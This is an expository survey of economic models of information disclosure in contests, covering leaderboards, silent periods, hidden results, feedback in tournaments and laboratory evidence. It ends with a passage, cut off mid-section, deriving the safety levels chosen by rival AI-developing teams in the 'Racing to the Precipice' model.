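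Showing progress in a contest for a discovery can encourage competitors who doubt that the goal is possible, but it can also make those who are behind give up. In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir study how an organiser should balance these effects. In their model, two equally skilled competitors face two stages. The first stage may be impossible. If it is possible, a competitor working at full effort passes it at a hazard rate of *k*. The second stage is certainly possible, and competitors who reach it finish it at a hazard rate of *u*.

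Full effort costs *c* per unit of time and half effort costs half as much, so competitors usually either work at full effort or quit. Everyone discounts the future at rate *r*. The organiser sees each breakthrough and can divide its money between an intermediate prize for the first stage and a final prize for the second.

### The prize that keeps a follower working

Suppose that a live leaderboard shows one competitor already in the second stage. This leader wins the final prize *R* at a rate of *u*, so it keeps working if *uR* is at least *c*, or

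*R* ≥ *c*/*u*

The follower would first have to catch up. If it did, each competitor would win at a rate of *u*, and a win by either would end the contest. The value *V* of being tied therefore satisfies

*rV* = *uR* − *c* − 2*uV*

which gives *V* = (*uR* − *c*)/(2*u* + *r*). The follower reaches this tie at a rate of *k*, so it is just willing to work when *kV* equals *c*. Substituting for *V* gives the condition for keeping it in the contest:

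*R* ≥ (*c*/*u*)(1 + (2*u* + *r*)/*k*)

Let *c* be 1, *u* be 0.5, *k* be 2 and *r* be 0.1, with time in years. A final prize of 2 is enough to keep the leader working, but the follower needs 3.1 to keep working. If *k* were also 0.5, making the first stage as slow as the second, the follower would need 6.4.

The extra money pays for a second competitor in the second stage, which shortens the wait for a winner. It doesn't make the leader work any harder, and it leaves less for the intermediate prize, which encourages work on the stage that may be impossible.

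### A leaderboard or full secrecy

Instead of running a leaderboard, the organiser could offer a single final prize and announce nothing until someone wins it. The competitors would then lose confidence more slowly, because they would not see each other's failures. Let *q* be the probability that the rival has passed the first stage, assuming that the stage is possible. While nobody has won, a competitor still in the first stage changes its belief *p* that the stage is possible at a rate of

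d*p*/d*t* = −*p*(1 − *p*)(*k* + *uq*)

With a leaderboard, the last bracket would be 2*k*. Bimpikis and colleagues assume the second stage is slower than the first, so *uq* is less than *k*.

In this comparison, both designs have the same expected budget, and the leaderboard prize is just large enough to keep a follower working. Hiding milestones makes it more likely that someone eventually completes the project, but projects that are completed finish sooner on average with a leaderboard.

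The table shows the size of these differences in the running example when the competitors initially think there is a 50 per cent chance that the first stage is possible. All the results assume that it is in fact possible. The figures come from solving the model's equations numerically. Each design has the same expected cost to the organiser. The last column shows the average value to the organiser of a discovery worth 1, allowing for the chance of failure and the wait.

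| Design | Intermediate prize | Final prize | Chance of success | Average time to success | Value to organiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard, follower stays | 1.00 | 3.10 | 54% | 1.3 years | 0.48 |
| Leaderboard, follower quits | 1.75 | 2.00 | 60% | 2.1 years | 0.50 |
| Full secrecy | None | 3.91 | 62% | 1.9 years | 0.52 |
| Silent period, then disclosure | 0.85 | 3.10 | 57% | 1.3 years | 0.50 |

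With the first leaderboard, both competitors give up after about 10 weeks if neither has passed the first stage. Under secrecy, a competitor that has not passed it continues for about 12 weeks, then quits even if its rival has succeeded, because it doesn't know that the stage can be passed. The rival then has to finish alone, which takes two years on average, instead of the one year it would take with both competitors in the second stage.

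At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the organiser in this example does best with secrecy. Bimpikis and colleagues also find that secrecy beats the leaderboard when the organiser and the competitors are patient. A less patient organiser might accept a lower chance of success to get the discovery sooner.

### Staying silent until a fixed date

A silent period is a compromise between these designs. The organiser promises to reveal nothing about the first stage until a fixed date, then to announce any progress made by then and any later progress as it happens. The organiser pays the intermediate prize only for breakthroughs made before that date, and two competitors share it if both succeed in time.

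The best date is when a competitor that has failed so far is about to quit, which is after about 11 weeks in the example. Until then, the competitors don't see each other's failures, so they lose confidence slowly. If one of them has succeeded by that date, the other learns, just before it would have quit, that the stage is possible, and it stays in the contest. If neither has succeeded, both quit.

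Bimpikis and colleagues prove that a silent period of this length is always better for the organiser than the leaderboard if the expected budgets are equal and the final prize is just enough to keep a follower working. In the example, the silent period raises the chance of success from 54 to 57 per cent and barely changes the time to success.

The proof that it beats full secrecy covers a narrower case, where the second stage is extremely slow and the competitors begin with enough doubt about the first. A silent period gives up some chance of success to keep two competitors in the second stage, which is more worthwhile when that stage is long. In the running example, a second competitor there raises the discounted value of the discovery by only 9 per cent. If a lone competitor needed 25 years on average to finish the second stage, the increase would be 56 per cent. Initial doubt probably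 matters because doubtful competitors quit early, so under secrecy a competitor that completes the first stage is more likely to be left alone.

This is why secrecy still beats the silent period in the table. But in another numerical example, Bimpikis and colleagues find that the silent period beats both alternatives for a wide range of second-stage speeds. That example has a much higher discount rate of 1 and only a 20 per cent initial chance that the first stage is possible.

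The organiser could also announce breakthroughs after a random delay. If announcements arrive at a constant rate once someone has succeeded, each week without one still makes competitors slightly more pessimistic. Announcing on a fixed date avoids this because competitors expect no news before then. Bimpikis and colleagues prove that the fixed date is better when the second stage is extremely slow.

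### Paying competitors to report their progress

An organiser that can't see breakthroughs has to rely on competitors to report them. A competitor that has just passed the first stage has a reason to stay silent, because its rival may hear nothing and quit, leaving the competitor to finish the contest alone. The intermediate prize has to be large enough to outweigh this advantage.

In the running example, being alone in the second stage is worth about 0.92, while being ahead of a rival that keeps working is worth about 0.60. An intermediate prize of 0.32, the difference, is therefore always enough to make a competitor report its breakthrough. A slightly smaller prize would also be enough, because the rival may already have passed the first stage and would then stay in the contest anyway. The silent period in the table has an intermediate prize of 0.85, so competitors would report their breakthroughs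 even if the organiser couldn't observe them.

An intermediate prize rewards progress and also reveals it. Netflix offered an annual progress prize to the team that had improved most, provided the improvement passed a threshold. Teams could post results on a live leaderboard at any time, but Bimpikis and colleagues report that most waited until shortly before the annual deadline. The contest therefore had silent periods even though Netflix had not imposed them. MathWorks, the company that makes MATLAB, does impose a silent period in its programming contests, which begin with a "Darkness" segment and let participants share their progress only later.

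Competitors need no such payment when everyone knows that the goal is possible and a follower would quit on learning that it was behind. A leader then wants its rival to know about its breakthrough, as in Kocourek's model of difficult research. The organiser, however, wants to delay the news so that both competitors have time to pass the first stage.

Full secrecy doesn't solve this problem, because each competitor increasingly suspects that it has fallen behind. Eventually both reduce their first-stage effort to *qu*/*k*, the level at which that suspicion stops growing. Bimpikis and colleagues suggest announcing the standings at regular intervals instead. If nobody has passed the first stage by an announcement, both competitors learn that they are still tied and return to full effort. Bimpikis and colleagues argue that this beats both the leaderboard and secrecy for some budgets, but they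 give only the intuition, not a formal result.

They expect an organiser of a long contest to make announcements less and less often at first, as doubt about the goal fades, and then more often near the end, when the main danger is that followers lose heart. Their proofs cover only two equally skilled competitors and two stages. If skills differed, an early breakthrough would also reveal that a rival was unusually able, which could discourage the follower more.

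In a later paper, *Dynamic Development Contests*, Khorasani, Körpeoğlu and Krishnan (2024) let the organiser vary the reward during the contest. They find that the organiser can then minimise the expected time to completion at the lowest possible expected cost. If its budget is too small for this, the organiser should spend the whole budget and also control information about the standings. Under the policy they derive, it immediately discloses each change in the standings with a probability that stays constant or rises as the contest goes on.

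### Hiding success and sharing the prize

A contest for a single breakthrough has no milestones, but the organiser can still choose whether to announce a success. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Contests for Experimentation*, study an organiser that needs only one success and doesn't care how soon it comes. They show that hiding successes and splitting the prize equally among everyone who succeeds before the contest ends can work better than announcing the first success at once and giving that competitor the whole prize. Hiding successes has this advantage only if the prize is shared in this way.

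They explain why with an example in which two competitors can each make up to two attempts. The prize is $40 and each attempt costs $6. There is an 80 per cent chance that the discovery is possible, and if it is, each attempt has a 75 per cent chance of success. *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation* (Deck and Kimbrough, 2017) later used these parameters, among others, in a laboratory.

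A competitor whose first attempt fails should lower its belief that the discovery is possible from 80 to 50 per cent. If it also sees its rival fail, its belief falls to 20 per cent. Whether it tries again depends on what it expects to win.

| Contest | Situation after a competitor's own failure | Expected winnings from a second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Results public, first to succeed takes all | Rival also failed | $3.75 |
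| Results public, prize shared | Rival also failed | $3.75 |
| Results public, prize shared | Rival succeeded | $15.00 |
| Results hidden, first to succeed takes all | Rival's result unknown | $2.34 |
| Results hidden, prize shared | Rival's result unknown | $7.97 |

After two public failures, each competitor expects to win $3.75 from a second attempt. This is the 20 per cent belief that the discovery is possible, times the 75 per cent chance of success if it is, times an average prize of $25 after allowing for a tie. It doesn't cover the $6 cost, so both competitors stop. Sharing the prize openly doesn't help, because it encourages a second attempt only when the rival has already succeeded and the organiser has the discovery.

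Hiding the results without sharing the prize makes things worse. A competitor can then win only if its rival has failed, and in that case the discovery is probably impossible.

If the organiser does both, a competitor whose first attempt failed has a reason to try again, because the rival may have succeeded. There is a 37.5 per cent chance of this, and it would mean that the discovery is possible and half the prize is still available. This possibility adds $5.63 to the competitor's expected winnings, and the possibility that both failed adds $2.34. The total exceeds $6, so the competitor tries again without knowing which is true. The organiser gains when both first attempts have failed, because the competitors would otherwise have stopped. The chance of at least one success rises from 75 to about 80 per cent.

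Halac and colleagues find the same effect when competitors work continuously. If results are public and the first to succeed takes the whole prize *w*, competitors facing a hazard rate of *k* and a cost of *c* stop when their belief falls to *c*/(*kw*). Adding competitors doesn't change the chance of success, because they reach that belief sooner. When results are hidden and the prize is shared, a competitor learns only from its own failures but expects to win only part of the prize.

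The 2015 draft of *Contests for Experimentation* gives an example in which there is a 90 per cent chance that the discovery is possible, with *k* at 2 a year, *c* at 0.4 and *w* at 1. With public results, two competitors give up after 0.90 years, and the chance of success is 87.5 per cent. With hidden results and a shared prize, each continues for up to 1.35 years, and the chance rises to 89.6 per cent. It peaks at 89.9 per cent with four competitors, because beyond four the smaller expected share of the prize outweighs the benefit of more people working.

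These gains are modest, but they don't require a larger prize. They do involve more duplicated work, which the model doesn't count against the organiser. Halac and colleagues also consider organisers that announce success only once a certain number of competitors have succeeded. Announcing the first success and announcing nothing are the two extremes of this rule. They find that in a broad class of contests, the best design combines such a rule with equal sharing of the prize, but they could not work out the best contest without any restrictions.

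Full secrecy with a single winner increases the chance of success in the two-stage contest of Bimpikis and colleagues but can reduce it here, where there is only one breakthrough to make. In the two-stage contest, a competitor that passes the first stage after a rival has secretly done so still has an even chance of the final prize, so the second stage has much the same effect as sharing the prize. With only one breakthrough, a rival's success leaves nothing for anyone else unless the organiser shares the prize.

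The organisers also have different goals. Bimpikis and colleagues' organiser discounts the future, so it benefits when a second competitor passes the first stage and speeds up the rest of the project. It therefore has a reason to reveal a success when the news would keep the follower competing. The organiser in Halac and colleagues' model gains nothing from a second success and is not harmed by delay, so it cares only about keeping competitors at work while nobody has succeeded. If everyone knew that the discovery was possible, hiding results would no longer help this organiser, and a public contest with a single winner would be best.

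### Laboratory tests

Deck and Kimbrough tested Halac and colleagues' four contests with 56 volunteers, mostly students, at the University of Alaska Anchorage. Volunteers attempted a discovery by drawing a poker chip from a bag. The bag had a 20 per cent chance of holding only black chips. Otherwise it held some green ones, and drawing a green chip counted as a success. The volunteers gave up $6 for each draw. They made choices for all four contests at five success rates, and one choice, picked at random, counted for their payment.

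At a success rate of 75 per cent, the theory predicts a second attempt after two failures when results are hidden and the prize is shared, but not when results are public and the first to succeed takes all. The volunteers were 60 percentage points more likely to try again in the hidden, shared contest. At the other four success rates, the difference was at most 7 points and not statistically significant.

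The theory predicted that the public contest would do better at a success rate of 25 per cent, but volunteers behaved almost identically in the two contests. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the incentive to choose differently was tiny. A second attempt cost $6, and by the theory's formulas it would earn about $6.06 on average in the public contest and $5.86 in the hidden one.

The theory failed more seriously in the hidden contest with a single winner. It predicts that nobody should try again after failing, because the rival may already have taken the prize. Many volunteers did try again, and at a success rate of 75 per cent they did so far more often than in the public contest with a single winner. They may have reacted strongly when they saw a rival fail but paid too little attention to the possibility of a success they could not see. Sharing the prize still raised second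 attempts when results were hidden, by about 15 percentage points at success rates of 50 and 75 per cent.

Volunteers also copied successful rivals when results were public and the prize was shared, as predicted. Deck and Kimbrough conclude that hiding results while sharing the prize encourages the most innovation, under a wider range of conditions than the theory suggests. But all the volunteers saw the four contests in the same order, beginning with the hidden, shared one. This order may have influenced their answers, even though they could go back and change them.

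Mostagir and colleagues tested the two-stage contest more directly, with 360 students in 528 contests. Each stage was a puzzle in which players had to fit items of a high enough total value into a knapsack with a weight limit. Players knew the chance that the first puzzle was impossible, which was 0, 20 or 40 per cent. The first player to solve both puzzles won $5. Anyone who quit before someone won could earn $1 by solving an easier puzzle without competition.

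When the first puzzle had a 40 per cent chance of being impossible but was in fact solvable, a silent period with a carefully chosen announcement date worked best. Fewer players quit, at least one player was more likely to solve the first puzzle, and both were more likely to reach the second. This supports Bimpikis and colleagues' main recommendation for contests with a very uncertain goal.

The other two designs had strengths opposite to those the theory predicts. With a live leaderboard, someone was more likely to solve the first puzzle, but followers usually quit when they learned they were behind. Under secrecy, if one player reached the second puzzle, the other was more likely to reach it too. Mostagir and colleagues found no sign that a rival's success encouraged followers.

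Part of the explanation may be the size of the prize. In the theory, followers keep competing when they can see a leaderboard because the organiser sets the final prize high enough. The experiment offered a fixed $5 prize, which may have been too little to stop a player who was behind from quitting for a fairly safe $1. In that case, the results would show the effect of revealing the standings when the prize is too small to keep followers competing.

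## Leaderboards and feedback in contests for the best entry

Many contests have no fixed goal. On Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, competitors submit predictions until a deadline, and the best score wins. A public leaderboard shows how each competitor is doing. A company that offers a promotion to its best employee runs a similar contest, but its managers may not reveal their ratings until the end.

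Organisers of such contests have different aims, and showing the standings can help with one and harm another. An employer benefits from everyone's work, so it cares about total effort. The sponsor of a design contest may use only one entry, so it cares how good the best one is. A research funder may also want a variety of approaches, in case the most promising one fails later.

### Wide gaps and close scores

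Aoyagi (2010), in *Information Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament*, analyses a two-round contest. In each round, two equally able competitors choose how much effort to exert. A competitor's score is its effort plus luck, and the higher total wins. After the first round, the organiser knows the gap between the scores and can announce it or say nothing.

Suppose it announces a gap of *g* points. One extra point in the second round changes the result only if luck would otherwise have cancelled the gap almost exactly. The chance of this is φ(*g*), the probability density of the difference in luck at *g*. Each competitor works until the cost of a little more effort, called the marginal cost, equals what that effort adds to its expected winnings:

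marginal cost of effort = prize × φ(*g*)

The condition is the same for both competitors, so their efforts are equal whatever the gap between them. When the gap is wide, an extra point helps the leader as little as it helps the follower. In Kocourek's patent race, by contrast, a leader works harder than a follower.

The next table assumes that the prize is worth 100, effort *e* costs ½*e*², and the difference in luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points.

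| What the competitors know | Chance that one extra point decides the contest | Second-round effort |
|---|---|---|
| The scores are level | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| The gap is 10 points | 2.4% | 2.4 |
| The gap is 20 points | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| Nothing about the gap | 2.8% | 2.8 |

Announcing the gap between scores raises effort when the scores are close and lowers it when they are far apart. With these costs, average effort is 2.8 with or without the announcement, because effort is proportional to the chance that an extra point matters, and the announcement doesn't change that chance on average.

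If marginal cost rises at an increasing rate instead of in a straight line, a competitor that learns of a tie adds only a little effort, because extra work quickly stops being worthwhile. The effort lost when gaps are wide then exceeds the effort gained at ties. Aoyagi proves that revealing nothing produces the most effort in this case, and that announcing the exact gap produces the most if marginal cost rises at a decreasing rate.

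The difference may be small. With a marginal cost of *e* + ½*e*² in the example, average second-round effort is 1.58 without feedback and 1.53 with it. An organiser would also find it hard to know which case applies, since economists have no settled view on how the marginal cost of effort curves.

First-round effort is the same under either policy. A competitor discourages its rival when it extends a lead, but encourages its rival to work harder when it narrows a deficit. Before the first round, these two cases are equally likely, so their effects cancel out.

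### What a score reveals about ability

A competitor with a low score may conclude that it was unlucky or that it lacks talent. Ederer (2010), in *Feedback and Motivation in Dynamic Tournaments*, adds abilities that nobody knows at the start. If ability simply adds points to the score, Aoyagi's results still hold, but a gap in scores discourages effort more than in Aoyagi's model because the leader will probably outscore its rival again.

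The results change if ability multiplies effort, so that an hour's work by a more able competitor produces more. A competitor that learns it is ahead then thinks its work is more productive and has a reason to do more, while one that learns it is behind has a reason to do less.

Feedback can raise output without raising total effort. Suppose both competitors start with an expected ability of 1 and would each make an effort of 1. After feedback, the leader's expected ability is 1.2 and the follower's is 0.8, and each adjusts its effort in proportion. Total effort is still 2, but expected output rises from 2 to 1.2² + 0.8² = 2.08, because the competitor who is probably better at the work now does more of it.

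Feedback also gives competitors a reason to work harder before it arrives. A high score in the first round can make a rival doubt its own ability and ease off. In equilibrium, each competitor expects the other to try this, so neither is fooled, but both still do the extra work.

Ederer isolates these benefits by assuming a distribution of luck for which a gap doesn't make extra effort less useful. Full feedback then raises total output. With the more realistic bell curve, a wide gap again discourages effort, and either giving or withholding feedback can be better. In one of Ederer's numerical examples, a competitor makes an effort of about 12 if it learns that it is 40 points ahead and about 5 if it is 40 points behind. Feedback lowers average second-round effort but still raises output over the two rounds. When the variance of ability is half as large, feedback lowers both total effort and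 total output.

Ederer distinguishes between telling people how to use their abilities better and telling them how likely they are to win. An employer would like to give only the first kind of information, but a performance review usually contains both.

### Announcing only that everyone failed

An organiser can also reveal part of what it knows. In *Interim Performance Feedback in Multistage Tournaments* (2011), Maria Goltsman and Arijit Mukherjee studied a two-round contest in which each competitor either succeeds or fails in each round. According to Aoyagi, who describes an earlier draft, they found that the organiser should announce only whether both competitors failed in the first round, and not who succeeded if either did.

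In a small example of this, two competitors compete for a prize worth 1. In each round, an effort of *e* gives a competitor a probability *e* of success and costs ½*e*². Competitors don't see their own results. The one with more successes wins, and a coin toss settles ties. The table shows each competitor's average effort, calculated numerically.

| What the organiser announces | First-round effort | Second-round effort | Total |
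|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Both results | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Only whether both failed | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

Competitors that learn they are tied both raise their effort to 0.5, but each still has the same even chance of winning. If the organiser announces when both have failed, each competitor works harder in the first round to avoid that extra effort in the second. Announcing when both have succeeded would make them work less hard in the first round, because success could then lead to the same extra effort. The organiser therefore does better not to announce a double success.

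Any such policy requires competitors to trust the organiser. A manager who could lie would always announce whatever made people work hardest, usually that the contest was close, so nobody would believe the announcement. If the manager could stay silent but not lie, Ederer argues that all the information would come out, because competitors would take silence as bad news. Aoyagi suggests leaving evaluation to a department that gains nothing from the competitors' effort.

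*When to Release Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament* finds that the timing of a single progress report affects how much the report changes total effort, but not whether total effort rises or falls. The effect is largest when the report is released at some point after the halfway mark.

### Feedback about one's own success

In *Optimal Feedback in Contests*, Ely, Georgiadis and colleagues (2022) let the organiser choose the feedback, the end date and the division of the prize together. Competitors work continuously at a cost of *c* per unit of time and succeed at a hazard rate of λ, and each can succeed only once. Everyone knows that success is possible, and the organiser wants to maximise total effort for a prize worth 1.

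Competitors won't take part if they expect to lose money, so their expected costs can't exceed the prize. The most effort the organiser can get is therefore 1/*c*. To reach this limit, the organiser must always award the whole prize and leave the competitors with no expected profit.

Let *R* be the share of the prize that a competitor expects to receive if it succeeds now. Working brings in λ*R* per unit of time and costs *c*, so the competitor just breaks even if

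*R* = *c*/λ

This calculation requires competitors to learn of their own successes immediately. Otherwise, a competitor that has worked for a long time suspects that it has already succeeded and that further work is pointless. In their slides for the paper, Ely and colleagues give the condition for competitors to keep working without any feedback until a deadline *T*. With λ set to 1, it is

e^(−*t*)*R*(*t*) ≥ *c* + ∫ e^(−*s*)*R*(*s*) d*s*

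where the integral runs from the present time *t* to *T*. The left side is the expected reward for working now, allowing for the chance that the competitor has already succeeded. The integral is there because a success now rules out a later one. The condition holds with equality if *R* is always *c*e^*T*. When *T* is 1, this is 2.7 times the reward needed with immediate feedback. The competitor would also work until the deadline, even after succeeding, but the organiser would still pay about 1.7 times as much per unit of effort.

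News of a rival's success is less useful to the organiser. Suppose there are two competitors, λ is 1 a year and *c* is 0.6, so a competitor must expect at least 0.6 of the prize to keep working. One of Ely and colleagues' designs divides the prize equally among everyone who succeeds within a fixed cycle and starts a new cycle if nobody does. With a cycle of 1.61 years, each competitor has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding. A competitor that succeeds therefore expects a share of 0.8 × ½ + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. A competitor that learned during the cycle that its rival had succeeded could win only half the prize, so it would quit. The organiser should therefore reveal rivals' results only at the end of each cycle.

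This design produces the maximum effort, but slowly. Ely and colleagues prove that the fastest designs end with a countdown. Once a set number of competitors have succeeded, the rest get a last chance before a final deadline, and the contest ends early if one more succeeds.

In the example, the countdown starts at the first success and lasts up to 1.10 years. The other competitor has a two-thirds chance of succeeding in that time. If it succeeds, it gets 0.6 of the prize and the early winner gets 0.4; otherwise, the early winner gets the whole prize. The early winner's expected share is therefore also 0.6. This contest takes 1.17 years on average, compared with 1.68 for the design with cycles, and produces the same total effort.

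The Netflix Prize similarly had a final 30-day countdown that began when a team first reached the target. A sponsor that needs only one success has less use for these designs, because a simple winner-takes-all contest would work equally well.

### When early effort deters later competitors

In *Optimal sequential contests* (2018), Toomas Hinnosaar finds a much stronger case for disclosure. His competitors arrive one after another and each chooses its effort only once. The organiser decides when to reveal how much effort earlier competitors have made. A competitor's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's effort. If the prize is worth 1 and a unit of effort costs 1, a competitor that makes an effort of *x* when total effort is *X* can expect a payoff of

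*x*/*X* − *x*

Suppose the last competitor sees that the others have already made a total effort of *A*. Its best response is to bring the total up to the square root of *A*. If *A* is 0.36, it adds 0.24, and if *A* is 0.49, it adds 0.21. When earlier effort increases, later effort falls by less than that increase, so the total still rises.

Competitors work harder when they know that later rivals will see their effort, because they want to deter those rivals. In Hinnosaar's model, total effort is highest when the organiser discloses each competitor's effort before the next one moves. Five competitors moving in sequence produce more total effort than 24 moving at the same time.

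With only two identical competitors, disclosure makes no difference in this version of the contest. The results for three are as follows.

| What the organiser discloses | Total effort | Highest individual effort | Lowest individual effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| The first competitor's effort | 0.750 | 0.375 | 0.188 |
| Every effort before the next competitor moves | 0.789 | 0.359 | 0.167 |

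Hinnosaar's *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* (2019) shows that the best disclosure policy depends on whose effort matters. Full disclosure produces the highest total effort but the lowest effort by the last competitor. Disclosing only the first competitor's effort produces the highest individual effort. This last result isn't general, because full disclosure slightly raises the highest effort under another payoff function in the paper.

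Each competitor in Hinnosaar's model acts only once, so none can ease off after taking a lead or fight back after falling behind. In Aoyagi's model, competitors choose again after each announcement, so a wide gap can make both stop trying. The case for full disclosure therefore fits firms that each make one large, irreversible investment better than teams that keep improving their entries. Hinnosaar also excludes contests in which the highest effort or score always wins.

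In *Chasing Contests*, a competitor that can act more than once may work longer if its rival can't see its progress. Chen and Liu give the example of a doctoral student who keeps putting off a half-finished project, and whose supervisor hires a research assistant to start the same project from scratch. News of the assistant's progress has less effect on a student who is more prone to procrastinate.

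### More attempts and better entries

An organiser that uses only the best entry benefits from extra effort only if that effort improves the best entry. Rieck (2010), in *Information Disclosure in Innovation Contests*, studies two firms that can each make two attempts at an innovation. Each attempt costs *c* and produces an idea whose quality is random and independent of earlier attempts. The firm with the best idea wins a prize of *p*.

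Suppose the firms see each other's first ideas, and measure quality by percentile, so that a random idea beats one at the 60th percentile 40 per cent of the time. What they do next depends only on the better of the two ideas:

- Both firms try again if it is below 1 − √(2*c*/*p*).
- Only the follower tries again if it is between 1 − √(2*c*/*p*) and 1 − *c*/*p*.
- Neither tries again if it is higher than this.

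If an attempt costs 8 per cent of the prize, the boundaries are the 60th and 92nd percentiles. When results are hidden, each firm can judge only its own first idea and tries again if that idea is below about the 69th percentile. The table compares the two policies using averages calculated from the model.

| First-round results | Attempts by both firms | Average percentile of the best idea |
|---|---|---|
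| Public | 3.21 | 78.8 |
| Hidden | 3.39 | 79.3 |

Public results prevent some wasted attempts, such as a second attempt by a firm already comfortably ahead. This reduces the number of attempts by about 5 per cent but lowers the quality of the best idea by only half a percentile. Rieck proves that secrecy gives the organiser a better winning entry if the prize is large enough compared with the cost of an attempt.

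The firms prefer disclosure because it lets them spend less. Rieck also finds that they would reveal their results voluntarily, so an organiser that wants secrecy has to enforce it. A leader in Kocourek's race often hides its progress, but in Rieck's contest each firm can use the disclosed results to avoid paying for another attempt.

The table below compares the assumptions and recommendations of these models.

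| Model | Main assumption | Aim | Recommended disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aoyagi | Equal ability, score is effort plus luck | Total effort | Nothing if marginal cost rises faster and faster, the exact gap if it rises more and more slowly |
| Ederer | Unknown ability multiplies effort | Total output | The gap, unless discouragement outweighs the benefits |
| Goltsman and Mukherjee | Each round ends in success or failure | Total effort | Only whether both failed |
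| Ely and colleagues | Each competitor can succeed once | Total effort | One's own success at once, rivals' successes only at set points |
| Hinnosaar | Each competitor acts once, in sequence | Total effort | All earlier effort |
| Chen and Liu | The leader procrastinates | The follower's persistence | Nothing until the contest ends |
| Rieck | Ideas are unrelated, only the best counts | Best entry | Nothing if the prize is large enough |

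### Evidence from laboratories and contest platforms

Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025), in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, tested whether the type of feedback changes total spending. In their contest, two players bid for a prize in two stages, both pay everything they bid, and the higher total always wins. In theory, competition drives the players' combined bids up to the value of the prize on average, whatever feedback they get.

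In the experiment, 180 students at NYU Abu Dhabi each played 20 rounds for a prize of 20 dirhams. After the first stage, players learned one of four things about their opponent's bid: its exact amount, whether it was higher or lower than their own, whether it was at least 5 dirhams, or whether it was at least 10.

Total bids exceeded the prize by 7.0 to 8.7 per cent across the four types of feedback, and the differences between types were not statistically significant. The margins of error are wide enough that a difference of about 5 per cent of the prize could have gone unnoticed. The experiment is still fairly good evidence that the form of feedback matters little in this kind of contest. It doesn't test whether giving no feedback would be better, because players experienced secrecy only in practice rounds.

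Leaders and followers reacted differently even though total spending barely changed. Suppose a follower bid nothing in the first stage and then learned that the leader had bid half the value of the prize. Goel and colleagues' estimates imply that the follower would bid nothing in the second stage about 48 per cent of the time, close to the predicted 50 per cent. The leader was also predicted to bid nothing in the second stage half the time, but the estimates imply only about 15 per cent. Players who had already spent more were also less likely to stop, although money they could not recover should not have affected their decision.

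Rieck cites another laboratory study, a 2008 experiment by Ludwig and Lünser, in which participants behaved differently when they could see their opponent's effort, even though the predicted efforts were the same with and without this information.

Two studies of public leaderboards reached conflicting results, as Goel and colleagues also note. In a 2021 study of Kaggle contests, Jorge Lemus and Guillermo Marshall concluded that leaderboards improve results on average. In a 2025 laboratory experiment by Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, a leaderboard reduced both effort and the quality of innovations.

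The difference may come from what competitors learn from a rival's high score. Kaggle participants often don't know how accurate a prediction can be, so they learn that a better result is possible, much like the encouragement effect in races where the goal may be impossible. In a laboratory search task where participants know the range of possible results, they mainly learn that the rival will be hard to beat, as in Rieck's model. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

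*Performance Feedback in Competitive Product Development*, Daniel Gross's 2017 study of commercial logo contests, found that feedback reduced participation but improved later entries. Designers with low ratings may give up, while those with high ratings learn what the client likes as well as where they stand. A sponsor could therefore receive fewer entries but a better winning design. A leaderboard that showed only rankings would probably discourage the same designers without helping the others as much.

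Most of the theory leaves out variety in how competitors approach the problem. Aoyagi and Hinnosaar treat effort as a single quantity, and Rieck assumes that each new idea is unrelated to the others. Competitors in these models cannot abandon their own approach and copy the leader's.

Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani ran a field experiment on a computational biology task, published in 2015. They compared groups that could see one another's solutions during the contest with groups that could see them only afterward. Seeing solutions during the contest helped competitors build on those that already worked, but it also led them to experiment less and try a narrower range of approaches. Measuring only total effort and the final best score would not have revealed this loss.

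A leaderboard that shows only scores gives competitors less to copy. The Netflix Prize leaderboard, for instance, showed how accurate each team's predictions were but not how the team made them. Netflix later benefited from having several approaches to choose from, because it could save engineering work by using a combination of two less accurate algorithms instead of the one that won the prize.

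## Information about rivals when speed costs safety

In the races and contests discussed so far, the worst a competitor could do was waste money or finish late. Some technologies can also cause an accident that harms everyone, and a developer can often go faster by taking fewer precautions. Its knowledge of its rivals then affects how much risk it accepts as well as how hard it works.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race of this kind between teams trying to build the first powerful AI system. Several later models build on it. The paper is best known for the claim that teams become more dangerous when they know more about each other's capabilities, but its formulas support this for some races and contradict it for others.

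### Capability minus safety

Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works safely. If it doesn't, there is a disaster.

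A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* now stands for enmity, or how much less a team gets when a rival wins safely than when it does so itself. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

The range μ shows how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score. With a range of 3, a strong team can be so far ahead that a weak one couldn't catch up even by dropping them all. With a range of 0.5, any team can overtake any other by taking enough risk.

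All teams choose their safety levels once, at the same time. Suppose there are two, and neither knows any capabilities, even its own. Both then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es*, so the team gains ε*es*/μ. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/2. The gain and the cost balance at

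*s* = μ/(2*e*)

If this is more than 1, both teams choose complete safety.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rival's. In equilibrium, safety rises in proportion to capability, so *s* = *ax* for some number *a*. A rival's score then rises by only 1 − *a* for each extra point of capability, and a team that lowers its safety by ε overtakes rivals up to ε/(1 − *a*) more capable than itself. This raises its chance of winning by ε/((1 − *a*)μ), and each such win is worth *eax*. The team would have won anyway with probability *x*/μ, so the added danger costs it ε*x*/μ. These balance when *ea* = 1 − *a*, which gives

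*s* = *x*/(1 + *e*)

again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take risks, and strong ones don't need to.

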